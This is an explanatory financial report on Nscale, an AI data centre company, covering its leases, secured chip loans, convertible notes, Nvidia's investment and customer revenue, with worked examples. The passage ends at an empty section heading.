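Construction takes longer than delivery of the chips. According to Computer Weekly, fixed data centers take 24 to 36 months to build, while modular ones, assembled from factory-made units, take only months. *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Monarch project was about to move from site preparation to building construction. The Next Web's March article put the first deliveries to Microsoft in late 2027, and one version of Nscale's web page gives a target of early 2028 for delivering the first phase. That leaves about 15 months between the start of building construction and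 the first deliveries, which is short compared with the usual time for fixed data centers.

The early work on site may save some time, and Nscale can open one building before finishing all three. But a delay would be expensive. If Nscale spent the $20 billion for the campus evenly over the 18 months before the first customer payment, at an assumed financing rate of 10% a year, financing would cost about $1.5 billion by then. Each month of delay would add roughly $170 million, not counting the cost of any servers already waiting for the building.

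### How a data center lease works

A data center landlord typically provides the building, the electrical connection and the cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. Landlords usually set the rent by the amount of power the tenant reserves. The WhiteFiber lease costs about $865 million over its term, or about $180 a month for each kilowatt. Tenants often pay separately for the electricity they use.

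Colocation tenants share security staff and backup generators, but a tenant that takes a whole building may have to cover more expenses. *Microsoft's Monarch Option* mentions that Microsoft signed 20-year "triple-net" leases for a data center in Atlanta. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

Nscale's leases resemble its take-or-pay contracts, except that Nscale is the one that has to pay even if it doesn't use the space. A customer's payments can cover the rent while both the lease and the customer's contract are running. Nscale has to pay the rent from other money if it gets the building before its servers are ready, or if the customer's contract ends before the lease does.

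At Madison, Nscale could owe rent after its customer's contract ends. Its customer contracts last 5.7 years on average, while the WhiteFiber lease lasts ten. If the Madison customer signed for the average term and both agreements started together, Nscale would still owe about $370 million of rent when the contract ended. The chips would also be near the end of their expected life, so a new customer might want new ones. Nscale could renew the contract, find another tenant or negotiate an exit from the lease, but only on the terms available at the time.

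### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. Under US and international accounting rules, a tenant records most leases longer than a year on its balance sheet, with the right to use the building as an asset and the rent it has promised to pay as a lease liability.

A tenant records a lease on its balance sheet on the day the landlord makes the space available, which can be long after the tenant signs it. Until then, accountants treat the lease much like an order for chips that have not arrived, and the commitment does not appear on the balance sheet. If the commitment is significant, the company describes it in the notes to the accounts, usually as a lease that has "not yet commenced".

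The liability is also smaller than the total rent, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than one due now. If the whole $865 million for the WhiteFiber site were fixed rent, paid in ten year-end payments of $86.5 million, and Nscale would pay 10% interest to borrow a similar amount, the liability would start at about $532 million.

| The WhiteFiber lease | Rent still to pay | Lease liability |
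|---|---|---|
| After signing, before the space is available | $865 million | None |
| First day of the lease | $865 million | About $530 million |
| After five years | $433 million | About $330 million |

At a lower interest rate of 8%, the liability would start higher, at about $580 million. The calculation excludes some payments, such as electricity charges that depend on use. Some colocation agreements are not leases for accounting purposes, for example if the landlord can move the tenant's machines to other space whenever doing so benefits the landlord. The tenant records the costs of these agreements as it uses the service.

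Companies often leave ordinary property leases out of the debt they report. Nscale's debt was $137.4 million at the end of June 2026, but it had committed to more than six times that amount under the WhiteFiber agreement alone. With the $860 million that Nvidia has guaranteed in Texas, the known total is about $1.7 billion for two sites, and the guarantee may cover only part of the Texas rent. To judge what Nscale owes its landlords, investors need both the lease liability and the rent on leases that have not begun.

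### What leasing saves

Nscale has to buy the servers whether it rents a building or owns it, so leasing reduces only part of the initial cost. At Monarch's cost of about $15 million per megawatt for buildings and power, building its own 40-megawatt site would cost Nscale about $590 million before servers. At Madison, it would instead pay about $87 million in rent in the first year. If servers cost $1.2 billion in either case, the full amount of the Madison loan, leasing would reduce the initial cost from about $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion, a little over a quarter.

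After about seven years, the total rent would exceed the cost of building, but the lease isn't necessarily a bad deal, because an owner has to finance the building. At 10% interest, financing $590 million would cost $59 million a year, only about $28 million less than the rent. The owner would also pay for repairs but would still have a building at the end. The comparison is rough because Monarch's cost includes a power plant, while a tenant at Madison would probably pay for electricity on top of rent.

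The speed of leasing may matter more than the difference in cost. A landlord with a finished building and a grid connection can save a tenant years of work, and Nscale's customers pay only once their capacity is ready. But rent stays the same if demand falls. An owner could postpone the next building or sell a site, while a tenant three years into a ten-year lease still owes seven years of rent.

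Nscale wants to own its infrastructure but still leases most of what it has running, because suitable buildings already exist for sites of tens of megawatts. When a customer wants hundreds of megawatts in one place, there may be nothing to lease, in which case Nscale has to build.

### Anyscale

Nscale is also buying a software company. On 30 July 2026, it agreed to acquire Anyscale, which is based in San Francisco and has about 200 employees, Reuters reported. Anyscale is behind the widely used open-source software Ray, according to The Next Web's *Nscale owns the power and the data centres*.

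Bloomberg reported the price of about $1.65 billion, citing a person familiar with the deal. Nscale declined to disclose the terms, so the July announcement did not show how much it would pay in cash and how much in shares. An all-cash purchase would take more than four fifths of the $2 billion Nscale raised in March. If it paid entirely in shares, it would keep that cash, which it needs for construction, but its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

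The deal would add no data center capacity and few, if any, chips, and even a cash payment would not count as capital expenditure on data centers. Companies report acquisitions separately in the cash flow statement, and much of the price of a software company usually becomes goodwill, the amount paid beyond the value of its identifiable assets.

The business case is that better software gets more work out of the same hardware. If Ray kept a group of chips busy 60% of the time instead of 50%, they would do 20% more work without new servers or power. But a customer that has reserved those chips under a take-or-pay contract would get that benefit, because it pays the same either way. Nscale would gain directly only if it charged for the software, used it to win customers or sold computing by the amount of work done. Reuters reported that Nscale expects the software to attract more customers.

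## What has Nscale borrowed, and on what security?

Nscale owed $5.52 billion on 30 September 2026, up from $137.4 million three months earlier. Convertible loan notes probably made up between two fifths and three fifths of that debt. Most of the rest was probably loans secured on chips and data centers. Between February and August, Nscale arranged $6.14 billion of loans and credit lines, and by the end of September it had probably borrowed between a third and a half of that amount.

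### The jump in the third quarter

Nscale had total debt of $5.5163 billion on 30 September, including amounts due within a year, and cash of $3.5759 billion, according to preliminary figures in the November amendment reported by EconoTimes. Its debt at the end of 2025 was $78.9 million.

Nscale's June debt looks small next to the loans it had already signed, for $1.4 billion in February and $790 million in May. Even if all of that debt came from these two loans, Nscale had drawn only about 6% of them. Signing a loan does not add to debt, because a borrower owes nothing but fees until it draws the money.

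By June, Nscale had also opened sites in Portugal and Norway. It must have paid for most of those chips in other ways, such as with the $2 billion it raised from shareholders in March or through its financing arrangement with Dell. Some lenders let a company draw on a loan to reimburse itself for equipment it has already installed, which could explain part of the third-quarter jump.

The convertible notes explain another part. Nscale announced $3.36 billion of them on 25 September, but some of the money came later. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's purchase of a further $1 billion in unsecured notes or non-voting shares was due to close around 16 November. It is unclear whether the $3.36 billion includes that sum.

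| At 30 September 2026, in $ billions | If the $3.36 billion includes Nvidia's later $1 billion | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 5.52 | 5.52 |
| Convertible notes | 2.36 | 3.36 |
| Other debt | 3.16 | 2.16 |

The middle column is more likely, because Dina, citing Bloomberg, counted $2 billion from Nvidia as part of the September financing. Both columns assume that Nscale had received the rest of the money by 30 September and that it counts the notes as debt at face value. If the total debt figure excluded the notes, Nscale would have had to draw about 90% of its loans and credit lines, including most of the $3.05 billion it arranged at the end of August. That would be very fast for loans paid out as equipment is installed.

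Nscale probably still held much of the newly borrowed money at the end of the quarter, since it had sold the notes only days earlier and its cash exceeded their value in either column. Debt minus cash was about $1.94 billion, which is a better guide than total debt to how much borrowed money Nscale had already spent. That figure will rise as Nscale spends the cash as planned.

Nscale's debt could rise to about $9.5 billion under existing agreements if it drew all its loans and credit lines in full and repaid nothing. It could reach $10.5 billion if Nvidia's later $1 billion were added to this and took the form of notes. The notes would no longer count as debt if they turned into shares at the IPO. But on 4 December, Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026), a Chinese news report, said Nscale had postponed the IPO until 2027, most likely until March.

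### How a loan secured on chips works

A young company with large losses would struggle to borrow billions without collateral. Lenders are more willing to make loans secured by particular chips and the contract under which a customer rents them.

In April 2025, when Nscale was less than a year old, it sought about $2.7 billion on the strength of a pending deal with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). Nscale had $78.9 million of debt at the end of that year, so little or none of the $1.8 billion in debt it had sought was outstanding by then. The loan it signed in February 2026 was mainly for customers who had already signed contracts.

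Suppose a customer signs a five-year take-or-pay contract for chips that cost $100 million to buy and install. A typical delayed draw term loan would work like this:

1. The parent company sets up a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), to own the chips and receive the customer's payments.
2. Lenders agree to lend the SPV up to $80 million. It usually pays a small fee on whatever it has not yet drawn.
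3. As the chips arrive and go into service, the SPV draws the $80 million in stages. The parent contributes the other $20 million.
4. The customer pays $40 million a year into an account that the lenders control. The SPV spends $12 million on power, space and staff, which leaves $28 million.
5. The SPV pays the lenders $16 million of the loan each year, plus interest. At 10%, interest in the first year is $8 million, so $4 million remains for the parent.

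After five years, the SPV has repaid the loan and still owns the chips, whatever they are then worth.

City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* also described Nscale's February loan as drawn in stages. This saves Nscale interest and protects lenders, because if a project stalls early, they have lent little and can stop lending. But Nscale may have to pay deposits on chips months before it can draw the loan, so it needs its own money for them.

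Lenders usually add other protections. In *Case Study*, Moody's listed several from a deal for WULF Compute, another data center company. WULF Compute had to repay its debt on a schedule, keep a reserve for debt payments, and limit further borrowing. Its income went through a "lockbox", an account that pays out money in a fixed order. Nscale's lenders may have asked for similar terms, but the WULF Compute deal is only a guide to what is common.

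### The five facilities

| Facility | Announced in 2026 | Size | Lenders or arrangers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European clusters | 12 February | $1.4 billion | PIMCO, Blue Owl, LuminArx and others | GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK |
| Narvik, Norway | 11 May | $790 million | ABN AMRO, DNB, Eksfin, Nordea and SEB | A 108-megawatt data center |
| Revolving credit facility | 7 July | $900 million | 12 banks | Expansion in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific |
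| Ward County, Texas | 31 August | Up to $1.85 billion | Arranged by J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs | GPUs, networking, storage and cooling |
| Madison, North Carolina | 31 August | Up to $1.2 billion | Arranged by J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs | GPUs, networking and changes to the site |
| Total | | $6.14 billion | | |

Nscale announced the February and May loans without giving their interest rates or maturities (repayment deadlines). It also did not disclose these terms for the revolving credit facility, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $900 Million Credit Line to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2026), or for the August loans, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* (2026).

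**European clusters.** The February loan was private credit, meaning that investment funds rather than banks led the lending. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) named Stonepeak and Neuberger as other investors in the loan. Blue Owl, one of the lenders, had already invested in Nscale's SAFE in October 2025. If Nscale failed, Blue Owl would be more likely to recover its loan than its investment in shares, because lenders are repaid before shareholders.

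Nscale said the loan would pay for part of its GPU purchases, so it needs other money for the rest. Most of the loan appears to be for customers with signed contracts, but Nscale said it would also provide liquidity for "pipeline clusters". "Pipeline" usually means business a company hopes to win. If Nscale draws money for these clusters before a customer signs, the lenders will have only the chips to rely on.

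The $790 million financing for Narvik consists of a $725 million term loan, which Nscale repays over time, and a $65 million revolving facility, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency, is one of the lenders. OpenAI was to be the site's main customer, but Microsoft is now due to rent Nvidia chips there, according to Tech.eu's *Nscale secures $790M financing to underscore commitment to Norway data centre* (2026).

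The loan agreement also has an "accordion", a provision for borrowing a second $790 million. Nscale (2026) said this would fund another 115 megawatts at Narvik. The lenders have not committed to this second amount and can still refuse it, although Tech.eu wrote that the accordion would give Nscale more money without renegotiating the loan. The $6.14 billion total therefore excludes it.

Nscale has a $900 million revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay the money and borrow it again. Nscale (2026) described the facility as flexible money for its expansion. That makes it useful for deposits and delays, which a loan tied to installed chips may not cover. The Energy Mag reported that Nscale did not disclose what security, if any, the banks received.

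The 12 banks include J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs, which Nscale had reportedly hired to prepare its IPO. Banks sometimes lend to a company partly to win more profitable work, such as selling its shares. Their willingness to lend is therefore weaker evidence of Nscale's financial strength than that of banks with nothing else to gain.

In August, Nscale announced that its loans for Ward County and Madison both had investment-grade ratings with stable outlooks. An investment-grade rating, BBB− or higher on the most common scale, means a rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. According to The Energy Mag, Nscale did not disclose the exact ratings or how much it initially drew. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the loans, but arrangers often pass much of a loan on to other investors.

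The ratings apply to the two loans, not to Nscale as a whole. A loan to a loss-making company's subsidiary can earn a good rating if a financially strong customer has promised to pay for the chips and the lenders have first claim on that money. CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, had already borrowed on similar terms. Its $8.5 billion loan matures in March 2032 and is rated A3 by Moody's and A(low) by DBRS, according to *CoreWeave Secures $8.5 B AI Infrastructure Loan, Achieves First Investment-Grade Rating*. A3 is three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. If Nscale's August loans matured at the same time, they would last about five and a half years, slightly less than its average customer contract.

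### What the lenders could claim

If an SPV stopped repaying its loans, its lenders could typically take over the chips, the money in its accounts and its right to payments from the customer. They could often also take over the SPV itself by claiming the shares its parent had pledged. Lenders might prefer that, because the customer could keep using the chips and paying for them while the lenders looked for a new operator.

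The chips are worth much less to lenders if they cannot stay where they are. Nscale rents the Ward County site from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin miner and data center owner. If nobody paid the rent, the lenders might have to move thousands of servers. The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia guarantees the rent for the first five years of the lease and Nscale's parent company guarantees it after that. The lenders cannot claim money under these guarantees, but the guarantees make the landlord less likely to shut the site.

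The rent guarantees do not show whether the parent also guarantees the loans. The Ward County borrower is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC, and Nscale did not mention a parent guarantee of either loan when it announced them in August. It is therefore unclear how much Nscale could lose if a site failed.

Suppose the SPV in the invented case fails while owing $48 million, and the lenders sell its chips for $36 million. Without a parent guarantee, the lenders lose the remaining $12 million because they cannot claim it from the rest of the group. If the parent guaranteed the debt, it has to pay the $12 million, perhaps with money it had set aside for another site. A parent might also give a limited guarantee, such as a promise only to finish the project, so that lenders are not left with an unfinished data center.

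Nscale's use of separate companies also affects who gets paid first. The Ward County lenders would normally have first claim on the assets of the Ward County SPV. Holders of the parent's unsecured notes could claim only what the SPV had left after paying its lenders, plus anything the parent owned elsewhere. Pledging more chips to lenders therefore leaves less to protect Nscale's other creditors.

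### Loan size and capacity

Nscale borrowed far more per megawatt at Madison than at Ward County, although it announced the two loans on the same day.

| Site | Maximum loan | Capacity | Loan per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | $1.2 billion | 40 MW | $30 million |
| Narvik | $790 million | 108 MW | $7.3 million |
| Ward County | $1.85 billion | 275 MW | $6.7 million |

Nscale did not explain the difference. The Energy Mag reports that Nscale lists 99 megawatts of power for the Madison site. Using that capacity would narrow the gap, but the loan would still be about $12 million per megawatt, nearly twice the Ward County figure.

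If servers cost $37 million per megawatt, as estimated for Monarch, they would cost about $1.5 billion at Madison and $10.2 billion at Ward County. The loans would cover about 80% of the cost at Madison and 18% at Ward County. The servers may be cheaper than those planned for Monarch, but Nscale would still need several billion dollars from elsewhere to fill the Ward County site in Texas. At the same price, the servers for Narvik would cost about $4 billion, so the loan there probably pays mainly for the building.

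The Ward County site also has less power than the loan announcement suggests, because Nscale's lease covers only the existing 234 megawatts. Ionic has agreed to supply another 89 megawatts if they become available, The Energy Mag reported. The increase needs regulatory approval, and Ionic will owe no penalty if it cannot deliver. Without the extra power, Nscale could not run all the planned equipment there and might not be able to draw the full loan.

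Madison's loan is the largest per megawatt, but less is publicly known about the customer whose payments will cover it. Microsoft is the customer at Ward County, where Nscale planned to install about 104,000 GPUs. Nscale has not named a main customer for Madison, according to The Energy Mag. The rating agency and the lenders have probably seen a contract, since an investment-grade rating would be hard to get without one, but outside investors cannot judge from the announcement how reliable that customer is.

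### What if the chips lose value faster than Nscale repays the loans?

Todorova warns that new chips could make older ones obsolete sooner than lenders expect. This risk matters most in the first years of a loan, when the SPV still owes most of the money. The table compares the $80 million loan with two invented paths for the chips' resale value.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips lose $20 million a year | Chips lose 40% of their value a year |
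|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $48 million | $60 million | $36 million |
| 3 | $32 million | $40 million | $22 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $20 million | $13 million |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $8 million |

The lenders can recover all their money by selling the chips at any point if the chips lose value steadily, but if the chips lose 40% a year, a sale in the first four years would leave them short, by as much as $12 million at the end of the second year.

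None of this matters to the lenders as long as the customer pays. After two years, the SPV owes $48 million plus interest, and the contract is due to bring in $84 million after running costs over its remaining three years. Lenders can therefore accept chips as security even if they expect them to lose value quickly.

But the customer's payments and the value of the chips could fall together. An AI company would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing had collapsed, and used chips would then sell for little. Suppose the customer in the example failed after two years, and the SPV found another that paid half as much. Revenue would fall to $20 million a year, but the SPV would still spend $12 million to run the chips. That would leave $8 million, well short of the $20.8 million due to lenders in the third year.

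How likely this is depends on the customer. Microsoft has large profits from other businesses and could keep paying for chips it no longer needed. A company that depends on raising money from investors might not be able to. Loans for Microsoft's sites are therefore safer than loans for a young AI company's sites, even if the chips and contract terms are identical.

Construction delays are another risk for lenders. Eastmoney reported that construction problems at Nscale's projects in Norway and the UK had contributed to the IPO's delay. The February loan is partly for clusters in those two countries, and the Narvik loan depends on a single Norwegian site. Lenders can withhold money they have not yet released, but repayment of what they have already lent depends on Nscale finishing the work so that the customer starts paying.

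Nscale's active contracts alone, worth $6.4 billion on 12 November, would barely cover its loans. If direct costs take 57 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the rough calculation for 25,000 chips, these contracts will leave about $2.8 billion over their remaining terms. Nscale probably owed $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion at the end of September, excluding convertible notes. The $2.8 billion would also have to pay for interest, engineers and administration, so Nscale needs to bring more sites into service to repay its lenders comfortably.

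A loan may also last longer than the customer's contract. If Nscale still owed a large sum when the contract ended, it would have to rent out old chips at market prices or take out a new loan, which can be hard to get. The newsletter *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reported in October that Nebius, another neocloud, had taken a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was quiet. It said neoclouds were stuck at the "takeout", the longer-term borrowing that replaces such a loan.

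Zitron's *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb* attacked CoreWeave, a similar business, around the time of its IPO, and lenders later gave the company an investment-grade loan. The loan shows that lenders remained confident, but chips will not be properly tested as security until a large customer stops paying and lenders have to sell or re-rent thousands of used chips at once.

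## How much money has come from shareholders, Nvidia and customers?

Shareholders had put about $3.3 billion into Nscale by March 2026, and investors bought another $2.36 billion of its convertible loan notes in September. Nvidia promised a further $1 billion for mid-November, but it is unclear whether Nvidia has paid. Customers have contributed far less, with Nscale's revenue totaling about $360 million from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026.

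### The share sales

Private companies usually sell shares in rounds labeled by letter. Nscale had disclosed a $155 million Series A by the end of 2024, according to GMT8 Press' *Nscale Rises Rapidly to Prominence in AI Infrastructure*. It raised much larger sums over the next 15 months.

| Round | Announced | Announced size | New money | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | December 2024 | $155 million | $155 million | – |
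| Series B | 25 September 2025 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Aker |
| Pre-Series C SAFE | 1 October 2025 | $433 million | $433 million | – |
| Series C | 9 March 2026 | $2 billion | About $1.57 billion | Aker and 8090 Industries |
| Total | | | About $3.26 billion | |

The $2 billion Series C brought in about $1.57 billion of new money, slightly less than the reported price of Anyscale. Nscale said the total included the $433 million SAFE, which investors had paid for the previous October, so adding up the announced sizes counts that money twice.

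Some of the Series B was probably not cash either. Aker's $285 million contribution included the land for the Norwegian data center.

Aker has been Nscale's most important shareholder in these rounds. It led the Series B and co-led the Series C, and its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, sits on Nscale's board. Nscale took over the two companies' joint venture in March, but the announcement gave no price for Aker's stake in the venture.

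The Series C valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, nearly five times the value implied by the price of Aker's 9.3% stake less than six months earlier. Aker co-led the round, which makes the valuation weaker evidence of Nscale's worth, because a higher price also raised the value of the shares Aker already owned. But the other lead investor, 8090 Industries, was not among the Series B investors that Nscale named and had no obvious reason to overpay.

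According to the Chinese report *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), the September filing lists three other shareholders with more than 5%: Nvidia, the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners and a trust linked to Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne.

### The convertible notes

By September 2026, Nscale was preparing to go public and seeking up to $3.5 billion before its IPO, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). It raised $3.36 billion in a round led by Third Point, the American hedge fund run by Daniel Loeb. Other investors included Nvidia, Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries, according to Stanciuc's *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026).

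Nscale told potential investors that its illustrative revenue of about $18 billion a year could produce adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion, according to The Next Web. That would be a margin of about 75%, whereas in the first half of 2026 Nscale's direct costs alone exceeded its revenue. Adjusted earnings also usually leave out depreciation and interest, which are among the largest costs of a company that borrows to buy chips.

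When the IPO is completed, the notes turn into shares at a discount of at least 10% to the IPO price. The discount narrows as Nscale's valuation rises, up to $30 billion.

Reports differ on what happens above a $30 billion valuation. The Next Web wrote in early September that the discount stops adjusting at that point, which would leave holders with a fixed percentage off the IPO price. After the sale, Stanciuc wrote that the conversion price stops changing, which would give holders a larger discount as the valuation rose.

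This example shows the difference, using invented terms except for the $30 billion threshold. In it, Nscale has one billion shares after conversion, so a $20 share price values the company at $20 billion. The discount is 20% at that valuation, 15% at $25 billion and 10% at $30 billion.

| Valuation at IPO | IPO price | Conversion price | Value of shares for $100 million of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
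| $20 billion | $20 | $16.00 | $125 million |
| $25 billion | $25 | $21.25 | $118 million |
| $30 billion | $30 | $27.00 | $111 million |
| $35 billion, if the discount stays at 10% | $35 | $31.50 | $111 million |
| $35 billion, if the conversion price stays at $27 | $35 | $27.00 | $130 million |

At a valuation of $35 billion, the two readings would differ by about $620 million on all $3.36 billion of notes. Other shareholders would bear that cost through smaller stakes in the company. Stanciuc's version deserves somewhat more weight because it describes the completed sale.

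The discount protects holders from a low IPO price, because they would get more shares, but it does not guarantee a profit. Nscale expects nearly all its existing investors to sign lock-up agreements that would stop them from selling for 180 days, Rijo reported. If that includes noteholders, a 15% discount would not cover a fall of more than 15% from the IPO price by the time they could sell.

### If the IPO is late or never happens

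Nscale has reportedly postponed the IPO until 2027, so the terms of the notes before conversion matter more than they did in September. It is unclear what interest the notes pay, when they mature, or what holders would receive without an IPO.

Convertible notes usually have fallback terms under which the company may have to repay them with interest at maturity, or they may turn into shares at the next private fundraising or at a price agreed in advance. Repayment would be the hardest outcome for Nscale because $3.36 billion is almost all of the $3.58 billion in cash it held on 30 September, which it needs for chips and buildings.

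A delay would also cost Nscale money if the notes pay interest. At an assumed 8% a year, six months of interest on the $2.36 billion Nscale received in September would be about $94 million. Companies often add such interest to the amount that converts to stock, which saves cash but gives noteholders more shares.

### How much of the money is Nvidia's?

Nvidia committed $2 billion, about 60% of the $3.36 billion. Half was due in September and half in November.

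The reports seem to conflict because they describe different parts of the deal. Nscale signed an agreement on 15 September to sell $2.1 billion of notes to a group of investors and $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia, according to 杨. By 25 September, the investor group's part had grown to $2.36 billion. 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nscale's announcement, reported that Nscale had received the $2.36 billion and that Nvidia's $1 billion would follow in mid-November. The $3.36 billion in the summary's title is the sum of the two.

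Nvidia appears to have bought $1 billion of notes in the first part as well. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that the November amendment showed a $2 billion commitment from Nvidia, while the September filing had disclosed only $1 billion. That also matches the original plan.

| | Sought in early September | Agreed by 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Third Point and other investors | Up to $1.5 billion | $1.36 billion |
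| Total | Up to $3.5 billion | $3.36 billion |

On this reading, the whole $140 million shortfall came from investors other than Nvidia, and Nscale's debt on 30 September probably included $2.36 billion of notes rather than $3.36 billion.

It is unclear whether Nvidia paid the second $1 billion, which was due around 16 November. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia would receive notes or non-voting shares "as applicable", which probably meant shares if the IPO had already happened. It had not, so Nvidia would presumably receive notes.

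Nvidia had already invested in Nscale before the notes. In September 2025, GMT8 Press reported that Nvidia's new capital for the company was nearly $700 million. If all of it had gone into the Series B, Aker and Nvidia together would have supplied about $985 million of the $1.1 billion, leaving $115 million for at least eight other investors. Nvidia more likely spread the money over several rounds, since it also took part in the SAFE and the Series C.

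### Shares without votes

Nvidia will be the only holder of Nscale's non-voting shares. Every other share will carry one vote after the IPO, according to Rijo. Part of Nvidia's stake comes from warrants, or rights to buy shares at an agreed price, that Nscale issued to it in the Series B.

Non-voting shares normally rise and fall in value with ordinary ones, but their holder cannot vote on directors or takeovers. This gives investors with voting shares a larger percentage of the votes than of the company. If Nvidia owned 12 of every 100 shares, all non-voting, an investor with nine of the 88 voting shares would own 9% of the company but have just over 10% of the votes.

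Nvidia could soon own more than a tenth of Nscale. At a $30 billion valuation and a 10% discount, Nvidia's $2 billion of notes would convert into about 7% of the company. That would add to its existing stake of more than 5%, which the new shares would dilute slightly. Without voting rights, Nvidia could not use its stake to make Nscale buy its chips, but it would still have influence as Nscale's main supplier and largest noteholder.

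### Is Nvidia financing its own sales?

Nscale has contracts for about 194,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia would therefore be helping to finance a buyer of its own chips. Critics call this circular financing and worry that a supplier can make demand for its products look stronger than it is by funding customers' purchases.

Suppose Nvidia buys $100 million of a customer's notes, and the customer spends all the money on chips that cost Nvidia $30 million to make. Nvidia gets its $100 million back, reports it as revenue, and holds notes with a face value of $100 million after spending only $30 million on the chips. An ordinary investor would have to spend $100 million to get the same notes, so Nvidia can afford to finance a customer that other investors consider too risky. If the customer fails, Nvidia may have to write off the notes long after it reported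 the sale.

Nvidia has made similar investments in other companies. In September, it bought non-voting shares in SB Energy, an energy developer, at 90% of the IPO price. Nvidia holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, Stanciuc reported.

Nvidia's $2 billion would pay for only a small part of Nscale's orders. At about $116,000 per GPU, the estimate for Monarch, the 194,000 GPUs would cost $22.5 billion. If Nscale could borrow 80% of the cost of new chips, however, the $2 billion would support $10 billion of purchases, enough for about 86,000 GPUs.

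Nvidia is one of several suppliers that own part of Nscale. Dell, which makes servers, and Nokia, which makes networking equipment, invested in the Series B, the SAFE and the Series C. Lenovo, another server maker, joined the Series C. Nscale announced a partnership with Nokia alongside the Series B and said it would expand its use of Dell's equipment.

The main reply to the criticism is that other companies have agreed to pay for the capacity. In September 2025, a year before Nvidia bought the notes, Microsoft signed a five-year, $6.2 billion agreement for data centers in Norway. Microsoft and Anthropic now account for 85% of Nscale's total contract value. If they use and pay for the chips, the demand is real even if Nvidia helped Nscale buy them.

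That reply is strongest for Microsoft, which can easily afford its contracts. The evidence from Monarch is more mixed, because two companies richer than Anthropic turned down the capacity on the terms available before Anthropic took it. Microsoft walked away during a review of its data centers, and Google declined after examining its own spending, according to a Semafor report that The Next Web summarized.

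Contracts also do little to protect Nscale while it is building its data centers. Nvidia could sell Nscale the chips and book the revenue, and Nscale could then lose the customer that was supposed to pay for them because of a delay.

### Supply, and Nvidia after Huang

Nvidia's investment does not oblige it to put Nscale first when chips are scarce. Dina reported that the investment also does not oblige Nvidia to give Nscale early access to new products.

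This could matter if Nscale's sites open late. On 22 October, the analyst Nick Patience asked Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Europe's energy problems. Huang replied that if a site is delayed, the computing equipment goes somewhere else. Nvidia can sell the same chips to another customer, but Nscale could lose its place in the queue.

Huang resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amendment and four days before Nvidia's second $1 billion was due. Vincent (2026), in *Jensen Huang Resigns as NVIDIA CEO*, reported that Huang left amid a corporate and national security controversy and that chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Reuters, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), said Huang had helped bankroll the AI industry.

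Patience expects little to change for Nvidia's customers in the short term, because demand for its chips does not depend on who runs the company and Nvidia plans its products years ahead. He is less confident about its investments, because he thinks a finance chief cannot easily replace Huang as Nvidia's main dealmaker. According to Dina's summary of a report in The Information, venture investors and founders also expect Nvidia to make fewer deals, and Nscale is among the companies whose deals depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace.

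Agreements that Nvidia has already signed should be safer than deals it has yet to make, because a change of chief executive does not normally release a company from its contracts. Nvidia would still have to buy the second $1 billion of notes if the conditions for the sale were met, and to honor its guarantee of Nscale's rent in Texas. Even so, a neocloud's landlord or lender might worry. The headline of Gioino (2026), *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*, quoted the view that Nvidia's backing had lost value within a week.

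Nscale will be more exposed to a change of chief executive at Nvidia when it next needs money. Nvidia supplied about three fifths of the September financing, and its participation may have reassured other investors. If a new Nvidia chief executive were less willing to invest, Nscale would have to raise more from others, perhaps from investors who wanted a larger discount.

### What customers have paid

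Customers' payments have covered only a small part of what Nscale needs. Its revenue since the start of 2024, about $360 million, is equal to about 4% of the combined $8.8 billion of shareholder investment and debt it had at the end of September. Revenue is only a rough guide to cash received, because customers may pay before or after Nscale provides the service.

A customer that pays in advance can help finance the chips it will use. If a customer pays $10 million when it signs a contract, and Nscale has to put down a $20 million deposit on the servers, the prepayment covers half the deposit. Nscale records the $10 million as a liability, usually called "deferred revenue" or "contract liabilities", until it provides the service. Companies generally do not count this as debt, but they may have to return the money if they fail to deliver.

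It is unclear how much Nscale's customers have prepaid, if anything. Its largest contract, with Anthropic, has probably brought in little cash so far because payments depend on delivery. Investors and lenders would have to provide most of the money for that project until the first chips were running.

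## How much more money do the signed contracts require?

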